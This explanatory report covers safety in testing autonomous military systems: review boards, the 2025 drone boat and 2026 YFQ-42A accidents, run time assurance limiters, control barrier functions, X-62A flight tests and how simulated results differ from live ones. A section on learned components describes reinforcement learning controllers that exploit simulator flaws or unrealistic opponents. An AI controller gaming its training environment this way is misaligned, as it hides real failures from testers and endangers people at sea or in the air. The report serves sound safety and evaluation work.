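At Edwards, an independent board reviews the safety plan. It normally includes at least a chairperson, a technical expert and an operations reviewer with experience operating similar systems, and none of them may have a personal stake in the test's success. The operations reviewer checks that the team has chosen the lowest-risk technique that still meets the test's objectives efficiently. This helps keep the test realistic, as long as realism is one of the objectives.

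The board sets the overall risk level, which determines who must approve the test. A squadron commander can accept low risk, and a group commander can accept medium risk. The authority to accept high risk lies with the commander of the Air Force Test Center, who has delegated it to the test wing commander. The approving commander can attach conditions but can't change the board's rating. Because a higher rating requires approval from a more senior commander, a team in a hurry has a reason to cut demanding runs until the rating drops.

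If the safety plan and the test plan conflict, the safety plan takes precedence. But the safety plan can change during the test, and Demsher says one possible reason is that it is "overly restrictive". The Range Commanders Council also lets range commanders accept risks above their normal limits if they understand the extra risk and its benefits and document the decision. A tester who wants the patrol boat to run at night among small boats should therefore tell the commander which failure the run could reveal and how the team will protect people.

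### The drone boat accidents of 2025

Two accidents in US Navy tests in mid-2025 involved boats much like the invented one. In the first, a crewed support boat was towing an autonomous vessel built by BlackSea Technologies when the vessel suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized, and rescuers recovered its captain from the water. The captain declined medical attention.

Weeks later, in July, the Navy held a test off California to show off the Pentagon's leading drone boats. One boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix a software fault, another struck its starboard side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. The boats came from rival builders, BlackSea and Saronic. Reuters obtained videos of the collision and published an account of both accidents that August.

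An anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from a combination of human error and software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Navy and both builders declined to comment. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which had bought technology for the tests, then indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the autonomy software suppliers. Reuters did not report that L3Harris's software had caused either accident, and the company defended the safety of its product.

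The account does not attribute either accident to a learned component, but it also does not rule out that machine learning played a part. Faulty communication between two programs is a familiar problem in ordinary software. The account does not describe the human errors or the precautions in the safety plans.

The accidents still suggest adding towing and stopped boats to a hazard list. The captain was in danger during a tow, which a planner might easily treat as a chore outside the test. A crew should physically isolate a drone boat's propulsion before towing it, so that no software command can start it. The collision shows that a stopped boat can be a hazard. If the patrol boat's range officer stops one boat while three others carry on at 30 knots, it becomes an obstacle in their path, so the plan in the table above stops every boat.

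### The YFQ-42A crash

The YFQ-42A, made by General Atomics, is one of the US Air Force's new uncrewed jets, meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. On 6 April 2026 one crashed shortly after take-off from the company's airport in the California desert. The crash injured nobody but destroyed the aircraft. According to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity.

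General Atomics and the Air Force reviewed the accident together, and the company changed the software. Ground tests continued in the meantime. Flights resumed on 20 May, 44 days after the crash, as Defense One reported in *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap*.

The fault was in the software that handles the basics of flight. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) distinguishes this from the mission autonomy software, the "AI pilot", which other companies supply and which sends manoeuvre commands to the flight software. The published explanation therefore suggests that the AI pilot was not at fault. It does not specify whether the autopilot had any learned parts, though a wrong figure for weight and balance sounds like an ordinary software fault. It also does not explain where the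 error came from or whether the safety review had considered it before the flight.

Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the programme for the Air Force, said that the response to the crash validated its policy of accepting "acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk". The crash did expose a fault before the aircraft entered service, and it injured no one. But one crash without injuries isn't enough to show that the Air Force had judged the risk well. If a ground check could have caught the miscalculation, the Air Force could have found the fault without losing an aircraft.

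### Should safety rules differ for uncrewed systems?

Helfrich's argument resembles CNAS's March 2025 proposal to make testing more efficient by adapting test safety policy to AI-enabled and autonomous systems. If losing a test vehicle kills nobody, testers can try harsher conditions sooner and learn from the losses.

Existing rules give the proposal some support. The Department of Defense standard puts the loss of a $10 million prototype in the same category as a death, so a purely financial loss can receive the highest severity rating. Reviewers at Edwards rate the loss of a smaller drone by its cost and count it as catastrophic once the damage reaches only $2.5 million. Range rules may also be too strict about people. *Study*, Carey's news report for Aviation Week, describes research which found that the national test range criteria for injuries from small drones were "overly conservative".

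An uncrewed test can still endanger people nearby. The captain who went into the water in 2025 was aboard the support boat. A drone is at least as dangerous to bystanders as a piloted aircraft of the same size and speed, so the Range Commanders Council requires drone tests to be no riskier than tests of piloted aircraft. Without a pilot, there is also no one aboard who might notice trouble and steer clear. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems notes that responsibility for safety then shifts from the user to the designer, developer and tester.

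Weapons make a live test more dangerous. A remote stop that cuts a boat's engine doesn't disable a gun on its deck, so an armed boat needs a separate way to disable the weapon and an exclusion zone that covers the weapon's range.

CNAS acknowledges that large uncrewed systems can still pose financial and operational risks. Reuters reports that American drone boats can cost as much as a few million dollars each. A programme with only a few prototypes may also have to stop testing if it loses one. These are good reasons for care, but a commander can risk money and delay far more freely than someone's life to learn what a test might reveal.

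The proposal is strongest if reviewers rate the danger to people separately from the danger to equipment. The standard already allows tailored rating tables if they are formally approved. Suppose the patrol boat costs $800,000 (another invented figure) and the navy wants to test it in a gale on an empty range. Capsizing would be a "marginal" loss, and a commander could reasonably accept a fair chance of it, as long as the launch stays in harbour and nobody goes out to recover the boat until the sea is calm.

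## Safety pilots and automatic limits during the test

Exclusion zones and engine stops limit harm after a system has gone out of control. Testers prefer to intervene earlier, while the system can still recover. Either a person takes over the controls, or an automatic device overrides the system when it gets too close to a safety limit. These safety interventions let testers try conditions that would otherwise be too dangerous, but each one also interrupts or changes the behaviour the test was meant to show.

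### A person who can take over

A safety pilot sits in the test aircraft with working controls and watches the experimental system fly. The uncrewed patrol boat would instead have a safety operator who watches from the launch or the shore and can steer by radio. The safety operator should not be one of the two sailors who use the boat. A sailor's order to break off is part of how the navy will use the boat, so the result counts as data, but if the safety operator breaks off the encounter, nobody learns how it would have ended.

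People can react to dangers that nobody listed in advance. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analyses a hypothetical test in which a neural network flies a wingman aircraft into formation with a crewed leader. If another aircraft strays too close, the wingman's safety pilot takes control until that aircraft has gone. But a pilot may react too late, and the paper also lists distraction, overload, fixation on a target and loss of consciousness among the ways a pilot can fail.

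*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how an automatic system saved an F-16 in May 2016 when people were too slow. The student pilot passed out in a hard turn, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, in another aircraft, called three times for him to recover. At about the third call, the jet's automatic ground collision avoidance system rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

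### How run time assurance works

That system is an example of run time assurance, with a human pilot in place of a learned controller. The overriding device, called a limiter below, has three main parts. A monitor compares the vehicle's position and motion with the limits. A backup controller computes a simple safe action, such as slowing down and turning away. A switching rule determines which controller's command, the main one's or the backup's, goes to the engine and rudder.

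The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems describes the limiter as a deterministic "wrapper" around the system under test. The limiter always produces the same output from the same inputs, so engineers can check it by ordinary methods without understanding the learned component inside. They also don't have to check the limiter again each time the developer retrains that component.

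The monitor has to predict an accident early enough for the limiter to act while the backup controller can still prevent it. The 2021 tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not crashed but can no longer avoid it. Engineers can calculate in advance the conditions in which the backup controller can still keep the vehicle safe, but for complicated vehicles they often have to use a cautious approximation, which makes the limiter act earlier than necessary. Alternatively, the limiter can repeatedly simulate the backup manoeuvre during the run and step in when the manoeuvre would only just work. This suits complicated vehicles better but depends on accurate predictions.

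The switching rule must also specify when the main controller gets control back. If this happens as soon as the danger has passed, the main controller may head straight for the limit again, and the vehicle can switch repeatedly between the two controllers. A "latched" limiter avoids this by keeping control until a set condition is met, such as a clear course or a person's approval. The choice determines whether a test encounter continues in altered form or effectively ends.

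False alarms are a problem in service and in testing. To find out when an automatic ground collision avoidance system should take over, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly at the ground and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded a recovery was not a nuisance if it began within 1.5 seconds of the last possible moment. One pilot said a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. In a test, a false alarm can stop a close encounter that the system under test would have handled well, so testers lose some of their most useful evidence.

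The US Air Force's X-62A, a modified F-16 for testing experimental flight controls, has had a limiter that acts abruptly since the late 1990s. It monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and hands control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, chief test pilot of the Air Force Test Pilot School, told The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, that things "still look like they're going bad initially" after a trip. He also said that, with the trips in place, every flight in which machine learning controlled the aircraft, including a mock dogfight in 2023, carried no more risk than normal F-16 flying. But the limits restrict the experimental controller to a smaller range of speeds and manoeuvres than the aircraft can perform.

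Testers can combine these protections. In the hypothetical formation flight, a limiter prevents collisions and keeps the aircraft inside its permitted area, the safety trips guard against excessive manoeuvres, and the safety pilot monitors everything. The limiter has to work within the trips' thresholds, or a trip would disconnect both it and the neural network. The team also plans to test the limiter with a scripted controller, so that the test doesn't depend on a neural network to produce the necessary dangerous situation.

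### Control barrier functions

A safety trip takes control away completely. Some newer limiters instead use a mathematical tool called a control barrier function to change a command only as much as safety requires. The version below is the simplest form of the one in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (Molnar, Kannan and colleagues, 2024).

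Engineers begin with a function *h*(*x*) that measures the safety margin, where *x* stands for the vehicle's state, such as its position and speed. The state is safe when *h*(*x*) ≥ 0. If the patrol boat must stay at least 50 metres from other vessels and *d* is its distance from the nearest one in metres, then

*h* = *d* − 50.

They then limit how fast the margin may shrink:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*.

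Here d*h*/d*t* is the rate of change of the margin, and α is a positive number that the engineers choose. The margin may shrink quickly when it is large, only slowly when it is small, and not at all when it is zero. If it always shrinks at the fastest permitted rate, the margin after *t* seconds is its starting value times e^(−α*t*). This approaches zero but never reaches it, so a boat that starts outside the 50-metre limit stays outside.

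Finally, the limiter selects the command closest to the main controller's output that satisfies the condition. It does this by minimising (*u* − *u*₀)², where *u* is the limiter's command and *u*₀ is the main controller's. If the main controller's command already satisfies the condition, it passes through unchanged.

### The limiter on the patrol boat

Suppose the patrol boat heads straight for a stationary target at 15 metres a second, about 30 knots, and the engineers have set α to 0.1 per second. The margin shrinks at the closing speed *v*, so the condition becomes

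*v* ≤ 0.1 × (*d* − 50).

| Distance from target | Highest permitted closing speed | Effect on an approach at 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 25 m/s | none |
| 200 m | 15 m/s | slowing begins |
| 150 m | 10 m/s | slowed to 10 m/s |
| 100 m | 5 m/s | slowed to 5 m/s |
| 60 m | 1 m/s | slowed to 1 m/s |

The limiter starts slowing the boat 200 metres from the target, so the boat takes 27 seconds to go from 200 metres to 60 instead of about 9. Even a boat on course to pass 60 metres to one side of the target would start to slow about 190 metres before its closest point. The testers therefore never see a fast, close pass, when the predictor has the least time to correct a mistake.

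The limiter is therefore also a safety restriction and belongs in the register with the others. It restricts the boat much less than the range's ban on approaching crewed vessels within 500 metres, because the boat can still do its normal job of following at 300 metres. A larger α would restrict it even less. At 0.3 per second, the boat would start slowing only at 100 metres, but it would have to brake three times as hard.

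The calculation assumes the boat's computer can command the closing speed directly, but the computer controls the engine and rudder, and the boat takes time to respond. The patrol boat coasts to a stop in 100 metres from full speed, so it has room to spare if the limiter acts at 200. A heavier boat that needed 225 metres to stop would still be moving at nearly 9 metres a second when it crossed the 50-metre line, assuming it slowed at a steady rate. Its engineers would have to include speed in *h*, for example by subtracting the stopping distance from the margin. A moving target also adds its own speed to the closing speed, and if it turns towards the patrol boat, slowing down may not be enough.

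Molnar and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their aircraft design, which does not account for limits on what the controls can deliver. Capping the commands would keep them within those limits but lose the mathematical guarantee.

The guarantee also depends on measuring distance correctly. If the limiter relies on the same radar that has just missed a dinghy, it will not intervene. To avoid this in a test, the navy can give each target boat a satellite positioning transmitter and send its position to the limiter separately. Because the limiter can fail in this way, the guidebook goes too far when it says that run time assurance allows testers to explore complex behaviour "without the risk of catastrophic failures". It also says that defining the safety boundary and checking it in real time is a significant challenge.

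### Flight tests on the X-62A

Engineers and the Air Force Test Pilot School tested a limiter based on control barrier functions on the X-62A. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) report 14 test points, or planned trials, over five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024. As far as they know, no one had used this kind of control on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft before. Singletary heads a company that develops such safety software.

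A human pilot flew every test and deliberately tried to break the limits. Some tests limited the load on the aircraft to between 0.2 and 4 g, where 1 g is normal gravity. Others limited altitude to between 18,700 and 22,700 feet, or set a geofence, a virtual boundary that the aircraft must not cross. The hardest tests combined all three limits, and in one of them the pilot repeatedly tried to break them for ten minutes.

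The limiter, called Guardrails, did not search for the smallest change to the pilot's command. It continuously predicted what would happen if the aircraft made a level 180-degree turn, its backup manoeuvre, and took the smallest safety margin along that path as *h*. It then mixed the two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command.

The share λ was close to zero far from a limit and rose to one at the limit. Blending requires less computing than searching for the smallest change, but near a limit it alters the pilot's commands whether or not they are dangerous.

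Guardrails completed all 14 test points. In one geofence test, it banked the jet until the jet was flying parallel to the fence, then held it there for about 25 seconds while the pilot tried to roll towards the forbidden side. The aircraft stayed within its altitude limits and did not cross the geofence. The load exceeded its limits by fractions of a g because the engineers had capped only the commanded load, and the aircraft's controls responded in a more complicated way than their model assumed.

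The flights also showed drawbacks of leaving the pilot some control. When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the aircraft bobbed gently as λ rose and fell. Guardrails also began to act well above the altitude floor, which a tester would count as a loss of realism. A stronger backup response would reduce the bobbing but leave the pilot less control.

A hostile human pilot is a demanding test of a limiter, because the limiter should work whoever or whatever gives the commands. But no AI pilot flew in these tests, and a learned controller might produce patterns of commands that no human would try. The tests also did not include avoiding other aircraft. Molnar and colleagues had combined a neural network controller with collision avoidance on a detailed model of the X-62A, but only in simulation. The proof behind Guardrails assumes a simplified aircraft and no wind. *Context-dependent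 Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) cites the difficulty of formally certifying blended designs as a reason to prefer a plain switch. The 14 successes are good evidence that the method works on a real jet within these limits, but they are little help in estimating how often it would fail.

### What interventions do to the data

Suppose the navy runs 40 trials of the patrol boat. The boat succeeds in 30 and fails in 4, and the safety operator stops the other 6. If the testers drop the stopped trials, the success rate is 30 out of 34, or 88 per cent.

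That figure is probably too high. The safety operator stops runs that seem to be going wrong, so the stopped trials are likely to be harder than the rest. The boat's true success rate over all 40 trials lies between 75 per cent (30 out of 40), if it would have failed in all six stopped trials, and 90 per cent (36 out of 40), if it would have succeeded in all six. The testers can't narrow that range without further evidence. Chance adds further uncertainty, because another 40 trials would turn out differently.

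Testers can usually repeat a run without distorting the results if the operator stopped it because a stray yacht had entered the range. But if the operator stopped it because of something the boat did, repeating the run until the boat completes it would remove likely failures from the results. The testers should agree before the first trial how to count each kind of stop, because afterwards they will know which choice makes the boat look better.

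Automatic limiters cause a less visible problem, because the trial often continues after they act. Suppose the limiter changed the boat's speed in 9 of the 30 successful trials and in none of the failures. Only the other 21 are known to be successes without the limiter's help. Without the limiter, the boat's success rate could be anywhere from 21 out of 40 to 36 out of 40, or 52.5 to 90 per cent. Testers can calculate this range only if they have recorded every intervention, including the original command and the one the boat received.

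### Replaying stopped trials in simulation

Simulation can narrow the range of possible results. The testers load the positions, speeds and sea conditions from the moment of each stop, then let the boat's software continue as if the stop had not happened. They repeat this many times, varying the target's next moves, because nobody knows what the target would have done.

Suppose the boat succeeds in nearly every replay of three of the stopped trials, fails in nearly every replay of one, and gives mixed results in the other two. Counting the two mixed trials first as failures and then as successes gives 33 to 35 successes out of 40, or 82.5 to 87.5 per cent, which narrows the range from 15 percentage points to 5.

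The simulation may be least accurate in these cases. The operator stopped the runs because the boats were close, turning hard or behaving strangely, and the simulation's builders probably had little data on such situations. If spray on the camera caused the trouble and the simulation has no spray, the replay will show a success that would not have happened at sea. Each replay with the wrong outcome changes the result by 2.5 percentage points.

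The testers can check the method on completed trials by cutting each recording shortly before the closest encounter, simulating the rest, and comparing the result with what happened. If the simulation predicts success in most of the four trials that failed, they should not trust its results for the stopped trials. Good agreement would be encouraging but not conclusive, because the completed trials were probably easier. The report should therefore give the original range of 75 to 90 per cent alongside the narrower one.

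Testers can sometimes avoid interventions altogether by having the limiter record what it would have done without acting. In a 2015 flight test called Have Raider, an automatic system for avoiding mid-air collisions worked this way, while the safety pilot provided the actual protection. *Beyond Safety Filtering* (2026) uses the same idea to measure how much learned driving controllers would rely on a limiter, calculating the size of each correction but carrying out the original command. The best controller trained with barrier functions scored 1.3 per cent on this measure, while one trained with a distance-based comparison method scored 10.0 per cent. The navy could do this with the patrol boat and a remotely controlled target on an empty range, where a collision would damage only equipment.

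### Whether to field the limiter

If the boat keeps its limiter in service, with the same settings and sensors, trials with the limiter on test the real system. The limiter's interventions are part of the boat's normal behaviour, and losing a suspect because the limiter slowed the boat down is a mission failure. The testers also have to test the limiter itself, including its false alarms and missed dangers. They can't rely on transmitters aboard the targets, because smugglers won't carry them.

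If the navy removes the limiter after the test, it fields a different system from the one it tested. The rule that an operational test must use the version units will receive, or a close equivalent, is a strong argument against removing it. Some learned controllers can also come to depend on a limiter. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning to train 880 simulated agents, some with limiters and some without, and tested each with a limiter on and off. In one spacecraft docking task, agents trained with a limiter succeeded 92 per cent of the time with it on and 34 per cent with it off.

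Such dependence was partly a matter of chance, since agents with the same training setup but different random starting values did not all develop it. On a simpler balancing task, the agents in the same comparison did equally well with or without the limiter. Penalising agents whenever the limiter intervened reduced the dependence, but not always enough. In the same docking task, agents trained with penalties succeeded 73 per cent of the time with the limiter and 46 per cent without it. A tester can't assume that a controller is independent of its limiter just because the developer tried to make it so.

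Later research supports both removing the limiter after training and keeping it in service. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, used a limiter and a safety reward during training so that the controller would learn the limits itself. Their humanoid robot then climbed stairs and avoided obstacles without a limiter. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) argues for using the same limiter in training and in service, so that the controller learns to avoid needless interventions. Training with a limiter need not make the controller worse at its task. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), controllers trained with limiters that left them enough freedom matched or beat those trained without one. Either design can be sound, but a controller meant to operate without a limiter needs to be tested without one.

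The patrol boat's classifier and predictor learned from recorded examples with no limiter involved, so they can't have come to depend on one in this way. The boat as a whole still could, because if its programmers tuned the route planning with the limiter switched on, they may never have noticed that the boat approaches other vessels too fast without it.

For the patrol boat, the better choice is to keep the limiter and run the final trials with its service settings. The limiter protects fishermen as well as testers, and the navy avoids guessing how the boat would behave without it. If the navy wants faster close approaches in service, it should raise α and repeat those encounters against remotely controlled targets, since trials at the old setting never included the faster approaches. However, a smuggler who notices that the boat always slows down near other vessels could escape by weaving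 through a fishing fleet, so the crews who play smugglers in the test should know how the limiter works and be free to try to exploit it.

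## What simulation can and cannot replace

When a safety restriction removes a condition from a live test, testers often use simulation instead. For example, the patrol boat's register lists simulated encounters as part of the substitute for night runs in dense traffic. That evidence is only as reliable as the simulation's match to real conditions at sea. Testers need simulation least in calm, safe conditions, but those are the conditions in which they can most easily check the match.

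### Live, virtual and constructive simulation

Armed forces classify simulation by whether the people and the equipment are real. Live simulation uses real people and real equipment, as when crews fight a mock battle. In virtual simulation, real people use simulated equipment. The two sailors might sit at their usual screens and watch over four simulated boats. In constructive simulation, the people are simulated too, so a computer can run thousands of patrols overnight, but programmed rules replace the sailors' judgement.

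Testers can also mix real and simulated parts within one system. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a survey of 235 studies, describe the mixtures that engineers use for self-driving cars. On the patrol boat they might look like this:

| Mixture | Real parts | Simulated parts |
|---|---|---|
| Software in the loop | The boat's software | Boat, sensors, sea and traffic |
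| Hardware in the loop | The software and the onboard computer | Boat's motion, sensor signals, sea and traffic |
| Vehicle in the loop | The whole boat, moving on empty water | Camera images and radar returns |
| Mixed reality | The boat, the sea and the live camera images | Extra vessels inserted into the images |

These names do not specify which parts of a test are real. A test report should therefore identify each of the following as real or simulated: the weather and coastline, the other vessels, the sensors, the positioning, the boat's motion and the boat's computer.

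Simulation is most useful where live trials would be dangerous, rare or impossible. A simulated dinghy can cut across the boat's path at night a thousand times without endangering anyone. Testers can combine a jammed radio with a failed radar, which might not occur in years of patrols. They can model an enemy jammer that the navy does not own, or try a secret tactic where no outsider can watch. If the navy has four boats but plans to buy forty, simulation can supply the other thirty-six. The Department of Defense's AI test manual, 5000.101, requires testers to combine live systems with virtual and constructive simulation so that they can explore failures safely, and treats the simulated results as a complement to live data.

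A simulated test is easy to repeat ten thousand times, which gives a very precise success rate for the simulated boat. But more runs don't correct errors in the simulation, so the rate can be precise but wrong for the real boat. Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error. A simulation that is milder than reality creates false confidence because it hides real failures, while one with faults of its own creates false alarms, and engineers waste time on problems the real system does not have.

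### Verification, validation and accreditation

The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025) explains how testers determine whether they can trust a simulation. Verification checks that the simulation works as its designers intended. Validation checks that it represents the real world accurately enough for its purpose. Accreditation is the official decision that it is acceptable for that purpose.

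If a programmer enters wave heights in feet where the patrol boat's simulation uses metres, verification should catch the mistake. If the wave model works as designed but leaves out spray on the camera, validation should catch the omission. A simulation without spray might still be accredited for estimating fuel use, but not for estimating how often the boat fails to detect a dinghy.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) sets the rules for any model whose results replace required live data in operational tests. The service's operational test agency decides whether to accredit a simulation, and it must set the acceptable error at the start of the process. It can accredit the simulation only for a stated use and only under the conditions for which validation is complete. Live trials used for validation must match the conditions of the simulated runs. Testers also may not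 validate a model with the data its builders used to create, fit or train it. For example, if engineers adjust a radar model until it reproduces the results of a sea trial, that trial can no longer show that the model is accurate.

Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that using real-world content in a simulation does not by itself show that simulated and real tests produce the same verdicts. Only 61 of the 235 studies they reviewed used more than one type of measure, such as sensor data together with safety outcomes.

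With too few live trials, a poor simulation can look valid. The guidebook describes statistical tests that assume simulated and live results do not differ, and reject that assumption only if the observed difference is larger than chance would readily produce. Suppose the simulation gives a 90 per cent success rate and the real boat succeeds in 7 out of 10 trials. If the true rate were 90 per cent, chance would still produce seven or fewer successes about 7 per cent of the time, so a test at the usual 5 per cent threshold would find no significant difference. Yet the simulated rate could easily be 20 percentage points too high. Testers following the manual therefore calculate in advance how many trials they need to detect a difference that matters.

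DOT&E reviews the validation plans of the programmes it oversees, but it now has fewer staff for this work. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the defense secretary ordered a cut from 126 authorised civilian positions to 30, and that the number had recovered to 45 by September 2025. Staff told GAO that they now cover programmes outside their background. GAO has also urged the Pentagon to test more often with digital twins, which are virtual copies of specific real systems. The department agreed and plans to revise its main test policies by the end of 2026. Programmes may therefore rely more on simulation while fewer specialists are available to check it.

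### Why learned components make simulation less trustworthy

Engineers can simulate a hull because they know which forces act on it, but they know much less about which features of the world affect a learned component.

Reinforcement learning causes the most obvious problem, because a controller trained this way repeats whatever earned a high score in training, including behaviour that works only because the simulator is wrong. If a simulated boat can turn at full speed without skidding, its controller may learn to avoid collisions at the last second. A controller can also learn to exploit unrealistic opponents. Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2026), in *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*, trained simulated fighters against opponents that never adapted, and they warn that the fighters may have learned to beat only a predictable enemy. Brazilian Air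 Force pilots recognised the resulting tactics from their own training, which shows that the tactics look plausible. That is weaker evidence than success in the air, and the researchers had no real flight data for comparison.

The patrol boat's classifier and predictor learned from examples with known answers, so they did not search a simulator for loopholes. They can still respond to sensor detail that a simulation leaves out, such as salt on a lens, flicker from a low sun or blocky video compression. Artificial images can also make the task harder, because the classifier may fail on odd textures that would never appear at sea.

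Some simulations skip the sensors. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) reports that the AI that flew the X-62A in air combat received its opponent's data directly. That data might take fewer than 100 numbers, while real sensors can produce megabits every second, along with false warnings and lost targets. If a simulation gives the patrol boat's predictor the true position of every vessel, it tests the predictor as though the radar and classifier never made a mistake.

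An experiment with a model car suggests that efforts to make simulation realistic should focus mostly on sensors. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) had two kinds of driving software steer the car, which carried a camera and a depth sensor, around obstacles on indoor tracks. They compared real driving with pure simulation, with a real car that received simulated images, and with a real car whose live images contained virtual obstacles. Errors in the simulated sensor data changed the car's behaviour more than errors in its simulated motion did. The setup with virtual obstacles in live images came closest to real driving and best reproduced the failures seen there.

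The navy could use the same technique to put a virtual dinghy into the patrol boat's camera images on an otherwise empty night range. No one would be at risk, and the darkness, spray and motion would be real. The software would also have to hide the dinghy behind real waves and add a matching radar echo, which is much harder than drawing an obstacle on an indoor floor. The boat's motion may matter more at sea because waves move both the hull and the camera.

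Training and testing a component in the same simulator is also a problem, because the training and test data then contain the same mistakes. Suppose the developer trains the predictor on simulated dinghies that never turn sharply. If the navy tests it in that simulator, the predictor will score well because the test has no sharp turns either. The AI test manual requires an independent test dataset that shares no examples with the training data, but it allows both to contain synthetic data. New images from the developer's image generator could satisfy that rule and still contain the same errors as the training images. A simulator built by a separate team is a better check. It may have its own errors, but where the two simulators disagree, testers would know that at least one is wrong.

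### How far simulated and real results differ

Robot arms are far simpler than patrol boats, but researchers can repeat the same task in simulation and in reality at little cost. Hickok (2026), in *SO-101 Bench*, ran five controllers on 45 arrangements of household objects, once in simulation and once on a real table. *DREAM* (2026), *SimFoundry* (2026) and *X2Real* (2026) report similar comparisons. Some of the gaps were very large:

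| Experiment | Controller or task | Real success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hickok | Best of the five controllers | 64% | 84% |
| Hickok | A controller called GR00T N1.7 | 24% | 56% |
| *SimFoundry* | Controller π0, stacking dishes | 100% | 34% |
| *SimFoundry* | Controller π0.5, stacking dishes | 100% | 64% |
| *SimFoundry* | Controller π0, putting away a marker pen | 48% | 4% |
| *X2Real* | Glasses on a wooden shelf | 70% | 0% |

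In Hickok's experiment, simulation overestimated the performance of all five controllers by 9 to 31 percentage points. In *DREAM*, simulated success was 7 to 14 points below real success, except in one case, where they matched.

Training may explain part of the contrast. Hickok gave the learned controllers their final training only on simulated examples, so the simulation was familiar to them and the real table was not. The controller in *X2Real* had trained on no simulated data, so the reverse was true. Hickok also attributes much of the gap on one group of tasks to a plastic bin that was far lighter in reality than in the simulation, and so easier to knock out of place. He recommends treating simulated success rates as an upper bound, but the other experiments show that testers cannot assume this in general.

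Simulation did better at ranking controllers. It ranked all five of Hickok's correctly, and *DREAM* found no pair in the wrong order. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) argues that preserving rankings and failure patterns matters more than matching absolute success rates. That is reasonable for a developer choosing between two versions of a classifier, but an operational tester usually has one boat to judge and needs to know whether it succeeds often enough.

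A simulator that ranks controllers correctly in one setting may not do so in another. Hickok cites a later study in which rankings of five controllers from SIMPLER, a well-known simulator, agreed only weakly with their real ranking. Simulation can also exaggerate differences. In *SimFoundry*, two controllers that stacked the real dishes every time were 30 points apart in simulation.

Many papers summarise how well simulated and real results agree with a correlation, which is 1 when the two rise together along a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review, reports a correlation of 0.989 across eight controllers for a simulator that generates video with a learned model. But a simulation that always gave half the real success rate would also have a correlation of 1. The correlation also depends on the choice of tasks. In *X2Real*,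 it was 0.96 for general tasks and 0.74 once the researchers included three that needed precision.

On one *X2Real* task, the controller usually succeeded both in simulation and in reality, but behaved differently in each. Similarly, the patrol boat might avoid a dinghy by slowing early in simulation but by swerving late at sea. Both count as successes, so the success rate would not show the difference, and testers should also compare the boat's speed and course.

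### Correcting a simulation with paired live trials

If testers know how far a simulation is from reality, they can correct for the difference. They run a large number of simulated trials, choose some of the same situations at random, and repeat those live. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied this method to robot arms. In its simplest form, the estimate is

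estimated live success = simulated average + average of (live − simulated) over the pairs.

Each success counts as 1 and each failure as 0. The large simulated set makes the first term precise, and the second term removes the simulation's average error, as *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) explains for the same estimator.

Suppose the patrol boat succeeds in 90 per cent of a very large set of simulated encounters (all figures here are invented). The navy repeats 40 of them at sea, and the boat succeeds in 32, compared with 36 of the same 40 in simulation. The average difference is (32 − 36)/40 = −0.10, so the estimated success rate at sea across the full set is 90 − 10 = 80 per cent.

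The 40 live trials alone also give 80 per cent. The simulation is useful only if it makes the estimate more precise, and that depends on how often the two results in a pair disagree. The totals of 36 successes in simulation and 32 at sea could come from 8 disagreements, with the boat succeeding only in simulation in 6 pairs and only at sea in 2, or from 4 disagreements, with the boat succeeding only in simulation in all 4.

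The standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from the truth by chance. It is the square root of the ratio of the variance, a measure of spread, to the number of trials. For the pairs, the variance is the share that disagree minus the square of the average difference. The simulated set is so large that its chance error is negligible.

| Method | Variance | Standard error | Live trials needed for the same precision |
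|---|---|---|---|
| 40 live trials alone | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 6.3 points | 40 |
| 40 pairs, 8 disagree | 8/40 − 0.1² = 0.19 | 6.9 points | 34 |
| 40 pairs, 4 disagree | 4/40 − 0.1² = 0.09 | 4.7 points | 71 |

If the simulation disagrees with the live result in 8 of the navy's 40 trials, the navy would do better to ignore it. If it disagrees in 4, the 40 live trials combined with the simulation provide about as much information as 71 live trials alone. The simulation has to match the results of individual trials, not just the overall success rate.

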